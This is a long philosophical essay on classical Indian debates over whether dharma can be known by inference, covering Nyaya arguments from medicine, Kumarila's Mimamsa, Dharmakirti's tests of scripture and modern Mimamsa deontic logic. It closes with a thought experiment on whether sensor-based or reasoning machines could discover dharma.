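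The next aphorism divides testimony into statements about things people can see in this world and statements about things they cannot. Vatsyayana explains that this division prevents anyone from concluding that only checkable statements count as testimony. He still needs a reason to trust the uncheckable ones.

### Three charges against the Veda

The *Nyaya Sutra* first deals with an objector's charges that the Veda contains untruth, contradiction and needless repetition (*Nyaya Sutras*, trans. Vidyabhusana, 1913).

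The charge of untruth concerns a sacrifice that is supposed to give the sacrificer a son. Couples often perform it and have no son. If the Veda is wrong where people can check it, they have little reason to believe it about heaven. The reply is that the rite always produces a son when performed without defects, so a failed rite must have had some defect in the procedure, the priest or the materials. Vidyabhusana's examples include wet fuel, stale butter, an unlearned priest and too small a fee.

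This answer would be fair if people looked for defects before the rite, when anyone can check whether the fuel is dry and the priest knows his texts. If a family took every precaution and still had no son, the promise would have failed a proper test. But a defender who looks for defects only after a failure will nearly always find one. The successes also prove little, because about half of all babies are boys.

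The charge of contradiction is that one Vedic passage prescribes sacrifice after sunrise and another prescribes it before. The answer in the aphorisms is that a man may choose either time and goes wrong only if he commits to one and then switches. The charge of repetition is that the Veda requires priests to recite certain hymns three times. But repeated words can have a use. They may make up a required number of syllables, and in ordinary speech people say "go on, go on" to make someone hurry.

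These replies are reasonable, and a Mimamsaka could accept them all. He would also think them sufficient, because in his view a text that nobody has refuted keeps its authority. Nyaya philosophers hold that validity comes from outside a cognition, so they still had to find positive evidence for the Veda.

### The argument from medicine

Aphorism 2.1.68 of the Nyaya Sutra (2.1.69 in Vidyabhusana's numbering) states that the Veda is reliable in the same way as spells and medical science, because its authors were reliable. With Vatsyayana's explanations, the argument runs as follows.

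1. People can test medical remedies and spells against poison, and these work.
2. They work because the sages who taught them knew the truth, cared about living beings and wanted to share what they knew.
3. The same sages saw and transmitted the Veda.

Therefore the Veda deserves belief, including the parts that nobody can test.

This is probably the best answer to Kumarila's complaint that an inference about dharma has no observed first case. A person can infer that a statement is true from having seen the speaker proved right before, without having seen anyone reach heaven by performing a rite.

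Mimamsakas objected that success in one field does not show that a person is reliable in another. Suppose a village doctor has treated a hundred people for a dangerous fever and all of them recovered. He also tells his patients that the agnihotra leads to heaven. One of them reasons that this is true because what the doctor said before proved true.

The inference only seems to pass Dignaga's three tests for a good sign. The patient knows that the advice comes from the doctor, and he knows that the doctor was right about fevers. He also knows of no case in which the doctor was wrong, but in ritual matters that is only because he cannot check the doctor's advice. The rule "whoever is right about one subject is right about others" has many counterexamples, and the doctor himself may be bad at predicting rain. The narrower rule "this doctor is always right" goes beyond what the patient has observed.

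The doctor, or somebody before him, learned to treat fevers by giving herbs to sick people and watching who got better. Nobody has watched where sacrificers go after death, so the most natural explanation of his success with fevers gives the patient no reason to think that he knows about heaven. Because the doctor is honest about medicine, the patient can reasonably conclude that he also believes what he says about the agnihotra, but this is evidence only about his beliefs, not about whether they are true.

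Now suppose a second doctor cures just as many fevers as the first. The first doctor recommends killing animals in sacrifice, while the second tells her patients that such killing leads to suffering. Someone who has consulted both would have equally good reason to believe each, and at least one of them is wrong.

A Nyaya philosopher could reply that the sages, unlike village doctors, must have perceived the powers of herbs directly. There are so many herbs, and they act so differently in combination and on different patients, that nobody could have discovered medicine by trial and error. The philosopher could add that such insight might well extend to the results of rites. This reply would help if true, but it makes the argument depend on yogic perception, which Mimamsakas deny. Generations of healers can also learn more than the reply allows by remembering which treatments worked.

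Freschi also notes that Mimamsakas treated what is the case and what people have to do as separate fields, with the Veda as the only independent authority on the second. A historian who knows exactly how a war unfolded, for example, is not thereby qualified to say what people should do next. Nyaya philosophers saw no such division in principle. The division fits Prabhakara's view better than that of Kumarila, who treats the link between the agnihotra and heaven as a fact.

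Jayanta could also point to a test within the Veda itself, the sacrifice by which his grandfather obtained a village. *Much Ado About Religion* (Dezso 2004) translates the report, in which the village came immediately after the rite. This evidence does not depend on the same people having composed the medical texts and the Veda. But a single success is weak evidence, particularly in a family with connections at court, where Jayanta's great-grandfather had been a royal minister. Even a long series of successes would still require an inference from sacrifices that bring villages to sacrifices that bring heaven.

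### From sages to God

Later Nyaya philosophers tried to link success in medicine to knowledge of dharma by treating the author as omniscient. *पौरुषेयत्वे नैयायिकाः*, a discussion of Nyaya views on the authorship of the Veda, describes how they came to equate reliability with omniscience. On this approach, the success of medicine shows that its authors were not just honest and well informed about herbs but had extraordinary knowledge, and someone with such knowledge of medicine could know everything else too, including dharma. Put this way, the argument assumes what the Mimamsakas had questioned, that knowledge of medicine is evidence of knowledge of dharma. A doctor who knew a great deal about medicine would cure just as many patients even if he knew nothing about heaven.

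Jayanta changed the argument more thoroughly. He pointed out that medicine has well-known human authors, such as the physician Charaka, whereas he took God to be the author of the Veda. The cures are therefore no longer evidence about the Veda's author. In Jayanta's version, medicine is only an example of the general rule that what a reliable author composes is true, just as the kitchen hearth is an example of the rule that where there is smoke, there is fire. The hearth helps to establish that rule, but it doesn't show that there is smoke on a particular mountain. Similarly, Jayanta still has to show that the Veda has a reliable author.

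He does this by first proving that God exists. The outline in *A Critical Edition of the Prāmāṇya Section of Bhaṭṭa Jayanta's Nyāyamañjarī* places this proof well before the chapter on God as the author of the Veda. The proof doesn't rely on the Veda, because it would be circular to use the Veda to prove that God exists and then use God to vouch for the Veda. Like other Nyaya philosophers, he argues from the world. Pots have makers, and the world, like a pot, is a product with an orderly arrangement of parts, so it has a maker too. A being who made the whole world must know everything in it, including which acts lead to which results.

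Mimamsakas attacked the comparison with pots. Every potter anyone has seen had a body and limited knowledge, so if the example supports a maker at all, it supports one much like a potter. Even if the proof shows that a God made the world, he might not have composed any books. The obvious reason to credit him with the Veda, that only an omniscient being could know what the agnihotra leads to, assumes that the Veda is right about this, which is the point in dispute.

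God became so central to Nyaya that philosophers read him back into the aphorism about medicine. *The Sarva-Darsana-Samgraha*, Madhava's fourteenth-century survey of the schools, lists the belief that God is a source of right knowledge as a tenet peculiar to Nyaya and cites this aphorism as proof. The aphorism mentions only reliable authors, and Vidyabhusana refers to sages when he explains it.

According to *Śrīharṣa Miśra's critique of Trustworthiness* (Munsi, 2017), the twelfth-century Vedanta philosopher Shriharsha argued that a speaker's reliability cannot decide whether a cognition is valid. He also argued that, even if it could, nobody could find a speaker who meets the Nyaya definition of reliability. The second objection is serious for scripture because a listener can form some opinion of a neighbour's honesty but has never met the Veda's author.

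### Jayanta on other people's scriptures

If a school bases the authority of its scripture on a reliable author, followers of other religions can say that their authors were reliable too. Jayanta considered more than one answer to this objection in his main work, the *Nyayamanjari*.

The stricter answer is to accept other scriptures only if they do not conflict with the Veda. The scriptures of the worshippers of Shiva pass this test, but those of the Buddhists fail because Buddhists reject the Veda. The test favors the tradition of Jayanta, who was a devotee of Shiva, but it cannot persuade a Buddhist, who would measure the Veda against the Buddha's teaching and get the opposite result.

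The more generous answer accepts nearly all established scriptures. In one version, God composed them all and appeared as the Buddha, as the founder of the Jains and as Kapila, teaching different people in ways that suited them. Their disagreements are then more about the means than the end. Jayanta compares the many paths they teach to the streams of the Ganges, which all reach the same ocean. He adds that contradiction alone cannot disqualify a scripture, because Vedic passages also conflict with one another.

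This view removes the need to choose between religions, but it makes scripture much less useful as a guide to dharma. If God composed both the Veda and the Jain scriptures, a man who wonders whether to sacrifice an animal needs a way to find out which was meant for him. The analogy with Vedic alternatives does not help much, because sacrificing before or after sunrise gives the same result, whereas animal sacrifice has opposite results according to the Veda and the Jains.

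Jayanta recognized a scripture only if it was widely accepted among respectable people, was not a recent invention or a product of greed, and did not teach conduct that decent people find repulsive. He wanted to exclude the Black Blankets, a sect in Kashmir whose men and women, in his description, wrapped themselves together in a single black cloth and "made various movements". Some rakes had made up the practice, he says, and King Shankaravarman (reigned 883 to 902) suppressed it because it was unprecedented, though he left the Jains and others alone. Jayanta advised the king, and Dezso finds in Jayanta's satirical play on religion that he had a large part in banishing the sect.

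These conditions could help a king decide which sects to tolerate, but they are much worse as tests of truth. The Buddha's teaching was also new once, and so, on Jayanta's own account, was the Veda when God first composed it. Respectable people accepted both the Vedic sacrifices and the Jain condemnation of them. A Mimamsaka would also notice that Jayanta now asks how the public has received a book instead of whether its author knew about the results of acts.

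### Dignaga's reduction of testimony

Buddhists faced a different form of the problem, because most of them did not claim a superhuman source for their scriptures. The lecture *Can human beings receive knowledge from non-human sources?* describes how they rejected infallible non-human sources but gave the Buddha's teaching a special status among human ones. Dignaga explained this status by treating testimony as a kind of inference, and Freschi lays out the reasoning this requires.

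1. A certain person says that the agnihotra leads to heaven.
2. He means it, because he said it.
3. What he means is true, because he is reliable.

Therefore the agnihotra leads to heaven.

Dignaga would have put the Buddha's teaching in place of the agnihotra. An opponent objected that this could not work for heaven. Someone who infers fire from smoke has seen fires, but nobody listening to a sermon has seen heaven, so the word "heaven" gives the listener only an idea, and he cannot know that anything corresponds to it. Dignaga replied in half a verse that the statements of trustworthy people are alike in not deceiving. He does not specify the likeness further. Picascia follows Krasser's interpretation, on which a trustworthy person's statements about things we cannot check are as reliable as his statements about things we can.

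If Dignaga meant this, his argument is very close to the Nyaya argument from medicine, and the village doctor is as much a problem for it. Prashastapada, whose Vaisheshika system also classed testimony as a form of inference, applied the same idea to the Veda. In the text Jha translated, he makes the authority of both the Veda and smriti depend on the speaker's.

The *Nyaya Sutra* already contains arguments against treating testimony as inference. Smoke goes with fire everywhere, but the meaning of a word depends on convention. Vidyabhusana's example is *yava*, which Aryas used for a long-awned grain and foreigners used for a different grain, panic-seed. So nobody can infer a thing from a word as they infer fire from smoke. This argument does not apply to Dignaga's view, because he infers the truth of a statement from the speaker's reliability.

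Uddyotakara answered him more directly. An opponent had argued that a listener who knows that a speaker is reliable infers that the statement is true, while one who checks the statement for himself perceives that it is true, so testimony adds nothing. Uddyotakara replied that the listener need not do either, because a reliable speaker's words give him knowledge whether or not he has looked into the speaker's reliability. The listener uses inference only afterwards, if he wants to confirm that he has knowledge. Jayanta developed this reply, and Graheli (2017), in *Bhaṭṭa Jayanta*, shows that he reused some of Kumarila's arguments in doing so.

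Jayanta's example is a sick man who asks a doctor for advice. If the man waits for independent evidence that the medicine works before taking it, he will stay ill longer. Most people in his position take it, and they are usually right to. Picascia thinks Nyaya explains such successes better than the Buddhists do, because on the Buddhist account people who act on unchecked advice generally succeed despite acting without knowledge.

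Jayanta made an exception for costly rites with unseen results. He thought people should confirm that the Veda is reliable before undertaking them. So for scripture, both he and Dignaga thought the listener should look for evidence about the author. They disagreed about whether this evidence produces the listener's knowledge or only assures him that he has it.

### Dharmakirti's three tests

Dharmakirti, though he wrote as Dignaga's commentator, did not think a listener could find such evidence. Whether a person speaks truthfully depends on virtues and faults in his mind, which nobody else can perceive. Others have to judge them from what he says and does, and people can fake both. His past record is not enough either because, as Dharmakirti observes, people who were trustworthy on one occasion go wrong on others. He adds that a person's statements have no necessary connection to the truth.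 From someone's words alone, a listener can infer only what the speaker wants to say.

Dharmakirti's objection is stronger than that of the Mimamsaka, who doubts that the doctor's success with fevers shows anything about heaven. Dharmakirti doubts that it guarantees even the doctor's next prescription. He seems to ask too much, since a hundred cures make the next one likely even if they do not make it certain. But his caution is reasonable where nobody can ever check. Picascia remarks that Dharmakirti's view of speech ends up closer to that of Shabara and Kumarila than to Dignaga's.

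Dharmakirti still had to explain what use scripture has, because he thought people who want to know the distant results of their actions have no other guide. In the first chapter of the *Pramanavarttika*, he proposes that they examine a scripture before relying on it. The examination has three parts, one for each kind of subject a scripture may cover.

- Perception must not contradict what it says about things people can perceive.
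- Inference must not contradict what it says about things people cannot perceive but can infer. For Buddhists, these include the four noble truths.
- What it says about wholly inaccessible things, such as which act leads to which rebirth, must be consistent with the rest of what it says.

He illustrates the third test with an example aimed at the brahmins. A scripture that teaches that demerit comes from desire and similar faults would be inconsistent if it prescribed ritual bathing or the agnihotra to remove demerit, because neither does anything about desire. A Mimamsaka could answer that the injunction promises heaven for offering the agnihotra and does not mention curing desire. He could also reject the premise, since he holds that an act is wrong because the Veda prohibits it.

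The second test is also less neutral than it looks. Buddhists thought they could prove by inference that there is no enduring self. The Veda would then fail the test, because it promises heaven to the same person who performs the rite. Mimamsakas thought they could prove that there is such a self, so the two sides would disagree about which scripture passes.

Even a scripture that passes all three tests may be wrong about what cannot be checked. Someone could write a book that describes the seasons accurately, reasons well about fire and smoke, and states without contradicting itself that people who plant mango trees are reborn as kings. Another book that passes the same tests could say that they are reborn as crows. The tests can rule out bad scriptures, but they give no reason to believe one of these books over the other.

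Dharmakirti accepted this. He says that Dignaga called such knowledge inference only because there was no alternative, and that it does not give certainty. He therefore does not count any scripture, including Buddhist scripture, as a means of knowledge. A reasonable person may still act on a scripture he has examined, much as a traveller without a map may take the more promising of two roads. Buddhists and Mimamsakas thus agree that human reasoning cannot establish what an act leads to in another life. Buddhists conclude that people have to act without this knowledge, while Mimamsakas think it must come from a text that no human being composed.

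### The work that inference does

These philosophers made an inference about the speaker of the scripture, though they relied on it to different degrees. None tried to infer from any feature of the agnihotra itself that the rite leads to heaven.

Dignaga holds that inference produces the listener's knowledge of unseen things, so the listener has no such knowledge without evidence that the speaker is trustworthy. Nyaya philosophers hold that a reliable speaker's words produce the knowledge, and that inference establishes afterwards that the speaker was reliable. Jayanta also needs inference to prove that God exists and composed the Veda. Dharmakirti uses inference to work out what a speaker means and to reject scriptures that conflict with reason, but he denies that it can confirm what the remaining scriptures say about the next life.

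Mimamsakas disagreed about whether ordinary speech counts as testimony. Kumarila's followers held that it does, but Prabhakara's followers, as Freschi explains, came surprisingly close to the Buddhists. They held that words have a natural power to inform, but that a listener's doubts about the speaker interrupt it. He has to infer that the speaker is reliable before he can accept what he hears, and by then he has already inferred the fact itself, so he learns nothing new from the words. Prabhakara's followers therefore counted only the Veda as an independent source of verbal knowledge, since it has no speaker to doubt.

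## How Mimamsa itself uses inference and rules of interpretation

Mimamsakas denied that anyone could infer which acts lead to heaven, but they constantly reasoned about dharma. They inferred the existence of Vedic injunctions that nobody they knew could recite, and they argued about what those still recited command. They saw no inconsistency in this, because they were reasoning about the Veda and not about the results of rites.

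### Injunctions that nobody has heard

Brahmins followed many rules that had no source in any Vedic text they knew. Manu, for example, tells them to worship their ancestors on the Ashtaka days, which fall on the eighth day of the waning moon in certain winter months. The opponent in aphorism 1.3.1 concludes that people can disregard such rules, since dharma rests on the Veda. Jaimini replies in 1.3.2 that the people who keep these rules also perform the Vedic sacrifices, so it is reasonable to infer that the rules have a Vedic source too.

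One hymn of the Atharvaveda praises a goddess called Ashtaka. According to Yoshimizu in *Kumārila on How to Denounce Buddhism as a Heresy*, Mimamsakas took this hymn as a sign of the Ashtaka ceremony and inferred that there must be an injunction to go with it. Yoshimizu says no modern philologist could make that inference.

Shabara's opponent compares people who rely on Vedic injunctions that nobody can recite to a man born blind who claims to remember a colour. When asked how he learned it, he points to another man born blind. A Mimamsaka therefore had to explain why nobody could recite such an injunction. One theory was that people had always inferred it and never recited it. Kumarila thought this was exactly the situation of the blind men, though Shalikanatha, a follower of Prabhakara, later defended the theory. Shabara himself thought that people had once known the injunction and forgotten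 it. Kumarila compared this explanation to calling a dead man as a witness, and pointed out that Buddhists could also claim a forgotten Vedic source for their scriptures.

Kumarila himself thought the missing injunctions are scattered among the versions of the Veda that other schools still recite. People don't find them because the schools are far apart, people are lazy, and the rules for daily life are buried in chapters about various sacrifices. Manu need not have studied every version himself. He could have asked people who had, and written down the meaning in his own words.

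Yoshimizu objects that Kumarila, like Shabara, could not produce the injunction. But Kumarila's theory is easier to confirm, because someone could travel to another school and listen for it. Kumarila warned his fellow theorists to imagine their faces if they rejected a rule and soon afterwards heard its source from a neighbouring school.

Jaimini calls this reasoning inference, but Kumarila classed it as presumption. He considered whether Manu might have arrived at the Ashtaka rule by mistake, learned it from experience, heard it from someone else or made it up to deceive people. Experience could not have taught Manu the unseen result of a rite, and anyone who told him about it could not have learned it from experience either. Kumarila thought mistake and deception were incompatible with the trust everyone placed in Manu. That left a Vedic injunction as the simplest explanation.

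### Conflict, custom and greed

Aphorism 1.3.3 rules out the inference when a smriti rule conflicts with an existing Vedic text. In Shabara's example, a smriti rule requires the priests to wrap a certain wooden post entirely in cloth, but a Vedic text requires the singer to touch the post while he sings. He cannot touch the post if it is completely covered, so Shabara rejects the wrapping rule.

Shabara does not treat every smriti rule that interrupts a Vedic rite as a conflict with the Veda. According to smriti, a priest who sneezes between two steps of a rite should sip water before he goes on, although in the Veda one step directly follows the other. Shabara keeps the rule because it disturbs only the order of the acts, and the acts matter more than their order.

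Kumarila defended the customs of good people using aphorism 1.3.7, under which a practice is accepted if people can find no other cause for it. But he did not think that everything good people do is dharma. Learned brahmins also farm, trade, sleep on soft beds and listen to music, as foreigners do, and no one regards these activities as dharma. Kumarila considered only the customs of northern India, between the Himalaya and the Vindhya mountains, and ranked custom below smriti because trustworthy authors had put smriti into a fixed form.

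Kumarila's treatment of cousin marriage shows how this ranking worked. Southerners were happy to marry a maternal uncle's daughter, though smriti forbade it and other people found it repugnant. Arjuna, a hero of the *Mahabharata*, seemed to have done the same when he married Krishna's sister Subhadra. Kumarila replied that Subhadra was a more distant relative. He was reinterpreting Arjuna's family relationships to fit the rule, so he can hardly have regarded Arjuna's conduct as independent evidence of the law.

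Aphorism 1.3.4 rejects a rule if people can see a worldly motive for inventing it. Shabara's example is a rule that gives a priest the cloth used in a certain offering. The priest may just have wanted the cloth. Kumarila describes how such rules arise. Priests know that a man who has begun a sacrifice must finish it, and that he will be free of them once it is over. So they ask for extra gifts in the middle, like labourers on a threshing floor busy getting their share of the grain, and tell stories about the good the gifts will do. The sacrificer believes them and pays because he knows that the Veda does prescribe some fees.

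This reasoning is sensible, since a rule that greed can explain does not need a lost injunction to explain it. But the Vedic fees also benefited priests, and a Charvaka would explain them in the same way. Kumarila can exempt them only because he holds that the Veda has no author who could have been greedy. A rule may also pass the test simply because everyone has forgotten who gained from it.

### The case against Buddhism

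Kumarila needed these limits because Buddhists also had scriptures, customs and a revered founder. If brahmins could infer a Vedic source for Manu's rules, Buddhists could infer one for the Buddha's.

Kumarila argued that Buddhism conflicts with the Veda. The Buddha was born a kshatriya, a member of the warrior class, but he taught and accepted gifts, which only brahmins were supposed to do. Kumarila asked how anyone could trust a man who had abandoned his own dharma to teach dharma correctly. He also argued that the Buddha's followers, mostly shudras and people outside the Vedic community, were unlikely to have preserved Vedic teachings. Other schools' texts contained sources for smriti rules about initiation, but Kumarila said no Vedic text supported building Buddhist shrines, worshipping at them or giving alms to shudras.

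Kumarila also thought the Buddhists, the Jains and several Hindu sects had worldly motives. He said they put on an "armor of dharma" by mixing some Vedic teaching into their books to win followers, gifts and fame. According to him, they preached harmlessness, truthfulness and compassion but made their living partly from spells, such as those to cure poison or control other people. He quotes a Buddhist verse whose speaker asks that all the evil of a corrupt age fall on him so that the world may be free. Yoshimizu recognises this as the vow of a *bodhisattva*, someone who aims to become a Buddha for the sake of others, but Kumarila dismissed it as rhetoric.

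Kumarila did not deny that harmlessness is a virtue, but he said that learning it from Buddhist or Jain scriptures makes it useless and unreliable, like milk poured into a dog-skin bag. Buddhists and Jains had argued that killing in sacrifice is wrong because ordinary killing is wrong. Kumarila held that such reasoning cannot reveal dharma.

The objection to the Buddha's birth as a kshatriya also seems to apply to Manu, who appears in the *Mahabharata* as a king and so was presumably a kshatriya too. Someshvara, a commentator on Kumarila, answers that the Veda approves of Manu. Kumarila had quoted the Vedic passage, which describes everything Manu said as medicine. To explain how an eternal text can mention a person, he appealed to the belief that the world passes through endless cycles, each with its fourteen Manus. The Buddha, however, does not appear in the Veda, and the *Chandogya Upanishad*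 does not include Buddhism in its list of branches of learning.

Yoshimizu calls Kumarila's argument anachronistic, because the Upanishad is older than the Buddha. A Mimamsaka would reply that the Veda has no date. But that reply again depends on the Veda having no author, which Buddhists denied. To them, the Upanishad does not mention the Buddha because it was composed before he was born.

The charge of conflict is also weaker than it looks, because Mimamsakas treat conflicting Vedic texts, such as those about offering before or after sunrise, as alternatives. A Buddhist could therefore say that his rule comes from an unheard Vedic text giving another alternative. Kumarila's best answer is probably that Buddhists rejected the Veda and had no reason to take their rules from it.

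### Whether inferred texts weaken the claim

Mimamsakas could infer an unheard Vedic injunction from a smriti rule without contradicting their claim that dharma itself cannot be inferred. The inference to an injunction rests on observed cases, since many smriti rules have known Vedic sources, whereas nobody has observed a rite leading to heaven. Mimamsakas also held that the rule about ancestors gets its authority from the inferred injunction, not from the inference.

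The inference weakens the practical side of the claim, because it makes people depend on a human author again. A man who worships his ancestors on the Ashtaka days knows the rule only from Manu, who could have misheard or misunderstood his informant. If Manu did, the man would be performing the wrong rite even if the original injunction were true.

Kumarila replies that all Vedic texts depend on memory. He says that between recitations, even the texts brahmins chant every day exist only in the minds of those who learned them. But many people learn the same words and can correct one another's mistakes, whereas Manu gave only the meaning, and nobody can compare it with the original.

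The argument also relies heavily on Manu's good character. A Buddhist who trusted the Buddha just as much could rule out mistake and deception in the same way and conclude that the Buddha must have had a source beyond ordinary experience. The inference is therefore useful to people who already revere the Veda and Manu, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept either.

### The winnowing basket

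Even texts that everyone could recite needed rules of interpretation. One of the seasonal sacrifices includes an offering made with a winnowing basket, a flat tray for separating grain from husks. The Vedic text gives a reason: "for food is prepared with it". In aphorisms 1.2.26 to 1.2.30, Jaimini considers whether this reason allows people to use anything else.

His opponent thinks it does. If the basket is suitable because it helps prepare food, a ladle or a cooking pot should be just as suitable. This reading also gives the words about food a purpose, which they otherwise seem to lack, since anyone could follow the instruction without them.

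Jaimini replies that the words only praise the basket. The text names no other utensil. The praise still has a use, because it encourages people to carry out the command, as praise does in ordinary life. He adds that injunctions would have no fixed limits if people could extend them by resemblance. A plough and an ox also help to produce food, but nobody would suggest making the offering with either.

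In ordinary life people often extend reasons. If a mother tells her son to take an umbrella because it will keep him dry, he can reasonably take a raincoat instead, because he knows what she wants and can see that a raincoat will achieve it. But the Veda has no author with a purpose, according to Mimamsakas, and nobody can see what makes a utensil suitable for an offering with an unseen result. The opponent is making an inference, with "helps to prepare food" as the sign and "is suitable for the offering" as the thing inferred. He knows of only one case in which the two go together, and only from the Veda.

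Despite this refusal to generalise, Mimamsakas did reason about similarity elsewhere. For example, when a sacrificer could not get the prescribed rice, they allowed him to use wild rice because it was the closest thing available. But they began from a rite he already had to perform and asked how he could most closely follow the text.

Mimamsa thinkers also ranked the kinds of evidence that show how to apply an injunction. *Mimamsa interpretation of Vedic Injunctions (Vidhi)* (Debnath 2018) lists six, ranging from a direct statement, the strongest, through what the words suggest, to the name of a rite, the weakest. For example, one injunction tells the priest to worship the household fire with a verse that addresses the god Indra. The verse suggests that he should use it to worship Indra, but the injunction directly mentions the fire, so he worships the fire. To follow the suggestion, he would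 have to infer another injunction about Indra, but he doesn't need one because an existing text already tells him how to use the verse.

The same ranking carried over into law. Keith cites Manu's rule that sons should divide their parents' property after both parents have died, because they have no power over it before then. He explains that in smriti, too, an express statement overrides a conclusion drawn only from what the words suggest.

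### The Shyena rite

The Shyena, or "hawk", is a soma sacrifice that is supposed to kill the sacrificer's enemy. The Veda prescribes it for a man who wants to harm an enemy, but also forbids harming any living being. Shabara, who excludes the Shyena from dharma, points out that the Veda never commands anyone to harm his enemies, but only prescribes a rite for someone who already wants to.

In *Mīmāṃsā deontic logic*, Ciabattoni, Freschi and colleagues (2015) used modern logic to show how both commands could hold without contradiction. They argue that any reasonable translation of the two commands into standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, leads to a contradiction. They therefore built a new logic from principles they found in Mimamsa texts.

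In their notation, O(A/B) means that A is obligatory given B, and □ means "necessarily". The other symbols are → for "if … then", ∧ for "and", and ¬ for "not". They added three axioms to an existing logic of necessity:

1. If doing A necessarily involves doing B, then whenever A is obligatory, B is obligatory under the same condition. (□(A → B) ∧ O(A/C)) → O(B/C)
2. If A and B exclude each other, they cannot both be obligatory under the same condition. □(B → ¬A) → ¬(O(A/C) ∧ O(B/C))
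3. If two conditions are necessarily equivalent, whatever is obligatory under one is obligatory under the other. (□((B → C) ∧ (C → B)) ∧ O(A/B)) → O(A/C)

The axiom about incompatible acts comes from the Mimamsakas' half-hen principle, according to which nobody can cook half a hen and keep the other half to lay eggs. The axiom about equivalent conditions comes from Shabara's discussion of who is eligible to sacrifice.

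The ban on harm becomes O(¬harm/⊤), where ⊤ stands for a condition that always holds. The Shyena command becomes O(Shyena/wants harm). Performing the Shyena necessarily involves harming someone, so O(harm/wants harm) follows by the first axiom. Harming and not harming are now both obligatory, but this is not a contradiction, because the half-hen principle excludes such a pair only when the conditions are the same. Here the obligation not to harm holds unconditionally, while the obligation to harm holds only for a man who wants to harm his enemy.

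Ciabattoni and colleagues proved that no contradiction follows. They also described a simple model with eight possible situations. In one, nobody wants to harm an enemy and nobody does any harm, so nobody breaks either command. They think this is what Prabhakara had in mind when he said that a prescription concerns what someone has to do but does not say that he has to do it. An earlier scholar, Theodor Stcherbatsky, had dismissed the remark as meaningless.

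The proof works partly because the logic lacks a rule that many people would take for granted: if harming is always forbidden, then it is forbidden for a man who wants to harm his enemy. Adding this rule would yield O(¬harm/wants harm), and the half-hen principle would then produce the contradiction. A defender could say that a specific command limits a general one, as the command to sacrifice an animal limits the ban on killing, but most Mimamsakas did not want to excuse a man who kills his enemy by magic.

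The man who does want to harm his enemy also faces conflicting commands on this account. If he performs the Shyena, he breaks the ban on harm, and if he doesn't, he breaks the Shyena command. He can satisfy both only by giving up his wish. It seems odd that he should break a Vedic command by leaving his enemy alone while he still wants to harm him.

### Later versions of the logic

van Berkel, Ciabattoni and colleagues (2022), in *Deontic Paradoxes in Mīmāṃsā Logics*, replaced the single logic with three, one each for Prabhakara, Kumarila and Mandana. They gave the logics of Prabhakara and Kumarila a separate symbol for prohibition, because Mimamsakas distinguished between a ban on lying and a duty not to lie. Someone who keeps the duty earns a reward, while someone who respects the ban only avoids a penalty.

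Kumarila's logic also has a weaker kind of duty for sacrifices that people perform only if they want the result. The only consequence of leaving out such a sacrifice is not getting that result. If the Shyena belongs in this group, a man who spares his enemy does nothing wrong. Prabhakara's logic doesn't make this distinction, since he held that anyone with the relevant desire has to perform the rite.

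Mandana's logic reduces every command to a statement about which act leads to which result. On this reading, the Shyena leads to the enemy's death, harming a living being leads to something bad for the person who does it, and both statements can be true. The solution is neat, but it makes animal sacrifice harder to defend against the Samkhya objection that a sacrifice can bring its promised result while the killing still brings something bad to the sacrificer.

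*The Gentle Murder Paradox in Sanskrit Philosophy*, an earlier paper by van Berkel, Ciabattoni and colleagues, compared the Shyena to a modern puzzle. People ought not to murder, but if someone does murder, he ought to do it gently. Since murdering gently is still murdering, standard deontic logic seems to imply that he ought to murder. The later Mimamsa writer Venkatanatha read the Shyena command similarly, as the best way to kill an enemy for a man determined to break the ban on violence. The 2022 study tested the three logics on this puzzle and several others. Mandana's logic solved all of them, and the other two solved most.

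Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi (2025) added an analysis of permission in *Mīmāṃsā on ‘better-not’ Permissions*. Modern logicians often call an act permitted when it is not forbidden. Mimamsakas used the idea only for exceptions to a ban or to a duty to refrain, and thought it better not to use these exceptions. For example, a brahmin in distress may live by trade, but he would do better to avoid it. Most everyday acts are not permitted in this sense, because no rule had restricted them. Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi also point out that such rules of interpretation work only on a closed body of commands, because in a conversation people can always add something that changes the meaning of what they said before.

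van Berkel and colleagues stress that no one can derive a new Vedic command by logic, since Mimamsakas regarded the Veda's commands as complete and unchangeable. The three axioms of 2015 fit this view. They can turn one obligation into another, but they never produce an obligation from facts alone, however many facts someone adds about fires, milk or heaven. This is what Mimamsakas believed about dharma and inference. It is not independent evidence that they were right, because the logicians took the axioms from Mimamsa texts.

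## Whether an inferring machine could discover dharma

No classical Indian author discussed thinking machines, so asking whether a computer could discover dharma means applying the schools' premises to a new case. The answer depends on what information the computer is given. A sensor machine learns only from cameras and other instruments, and from records of what people did and what happened to them. A language model learns from human writing, including the Veda and the books of people who rejected it. A ritual program starts from the text of the Veda and the Mimamsa rules for interpreting it.

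### A machine with sensors and records

Suppose the sensor machine has a century of records on every household in a country, showing who offered the agnihotra, who fell ill, whose crops failed and when each person died. It could work out whether sacrificers live longer than their neighbours. It could also test whether the Kariri brings rain, since Kumarila's regress argument does not rule out such a test. But the records end at death, so they contain no case of a sacrificer who reached heaven. If a clerk adds such a case because the family priest vouched for it, the new entry is testimony rather than an observation.

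Mimamsakas would have to say that this machine cannot know dharma, and their opponents would mostly agree. A Nyaya philosopher could allow it to infer that the world has a maker, since the Nyaya proof starts from pots and other visible things, but the machine would not learn from this which acts lead to heaven. A Buddhist could allow it to infer that craving causes misery, but Dharmakirti denied that reasoning can establish which act leads to which rebirth. The schools agree this far because all three accept that ordinary faculties cannot observe what an act leads to after death.

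A defender of the machine might answer that instruments detect radio waves and magnetic fields, which humans cannot sense, so Kumarila cannot assume, as he does with the Buddha, that the machine perceives only the kinds of things we do. This is a fair objection to his principle, but it doesn't show that the machine could discover dharma. An instrument registers only what affects it. Shabara defined heaven as happiness, and it is hard to see how a dead man's happiness could affect an instrument.

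Jayanta and Shantarakshita hold that prejudices keep a mind from knowing everything. A camera has no prejudices, yet it records only what is in front of it. Kumarila could cite this to support his view that removing a man's prejudices does not extend his sight. A Buddhist would answer that a camera has no mind to purify, so its limits are not evidence about the limits of a sage.

### Why greater reasoning power does not help

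AI systems now reason well enough to settle questions that defeated mathematicians for decades. Suppose someone asks such a system about operators, which are rules that move the points of a space. They ask whether every operator of a certain well-behaved kind, acting on an infinite-dimensional space, keeps some smaller part of that space within itself, and the system answers by constructing one that does not.

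The system would need no new observation to do this, because the definitions already determine the answer and people lack only the steps that lead to it. The agnihotra is different. People in two possible worlds could perform the same rites, live the same lives and die at the same ages, while sacrificers go to heaven in only one of the worlds. The sensor machine would receive the same data in both, so it would reach the same conclusion in both and be wrong in one. Better reasoning would not help, because the machine would still lack a premise about where sacrificers go.

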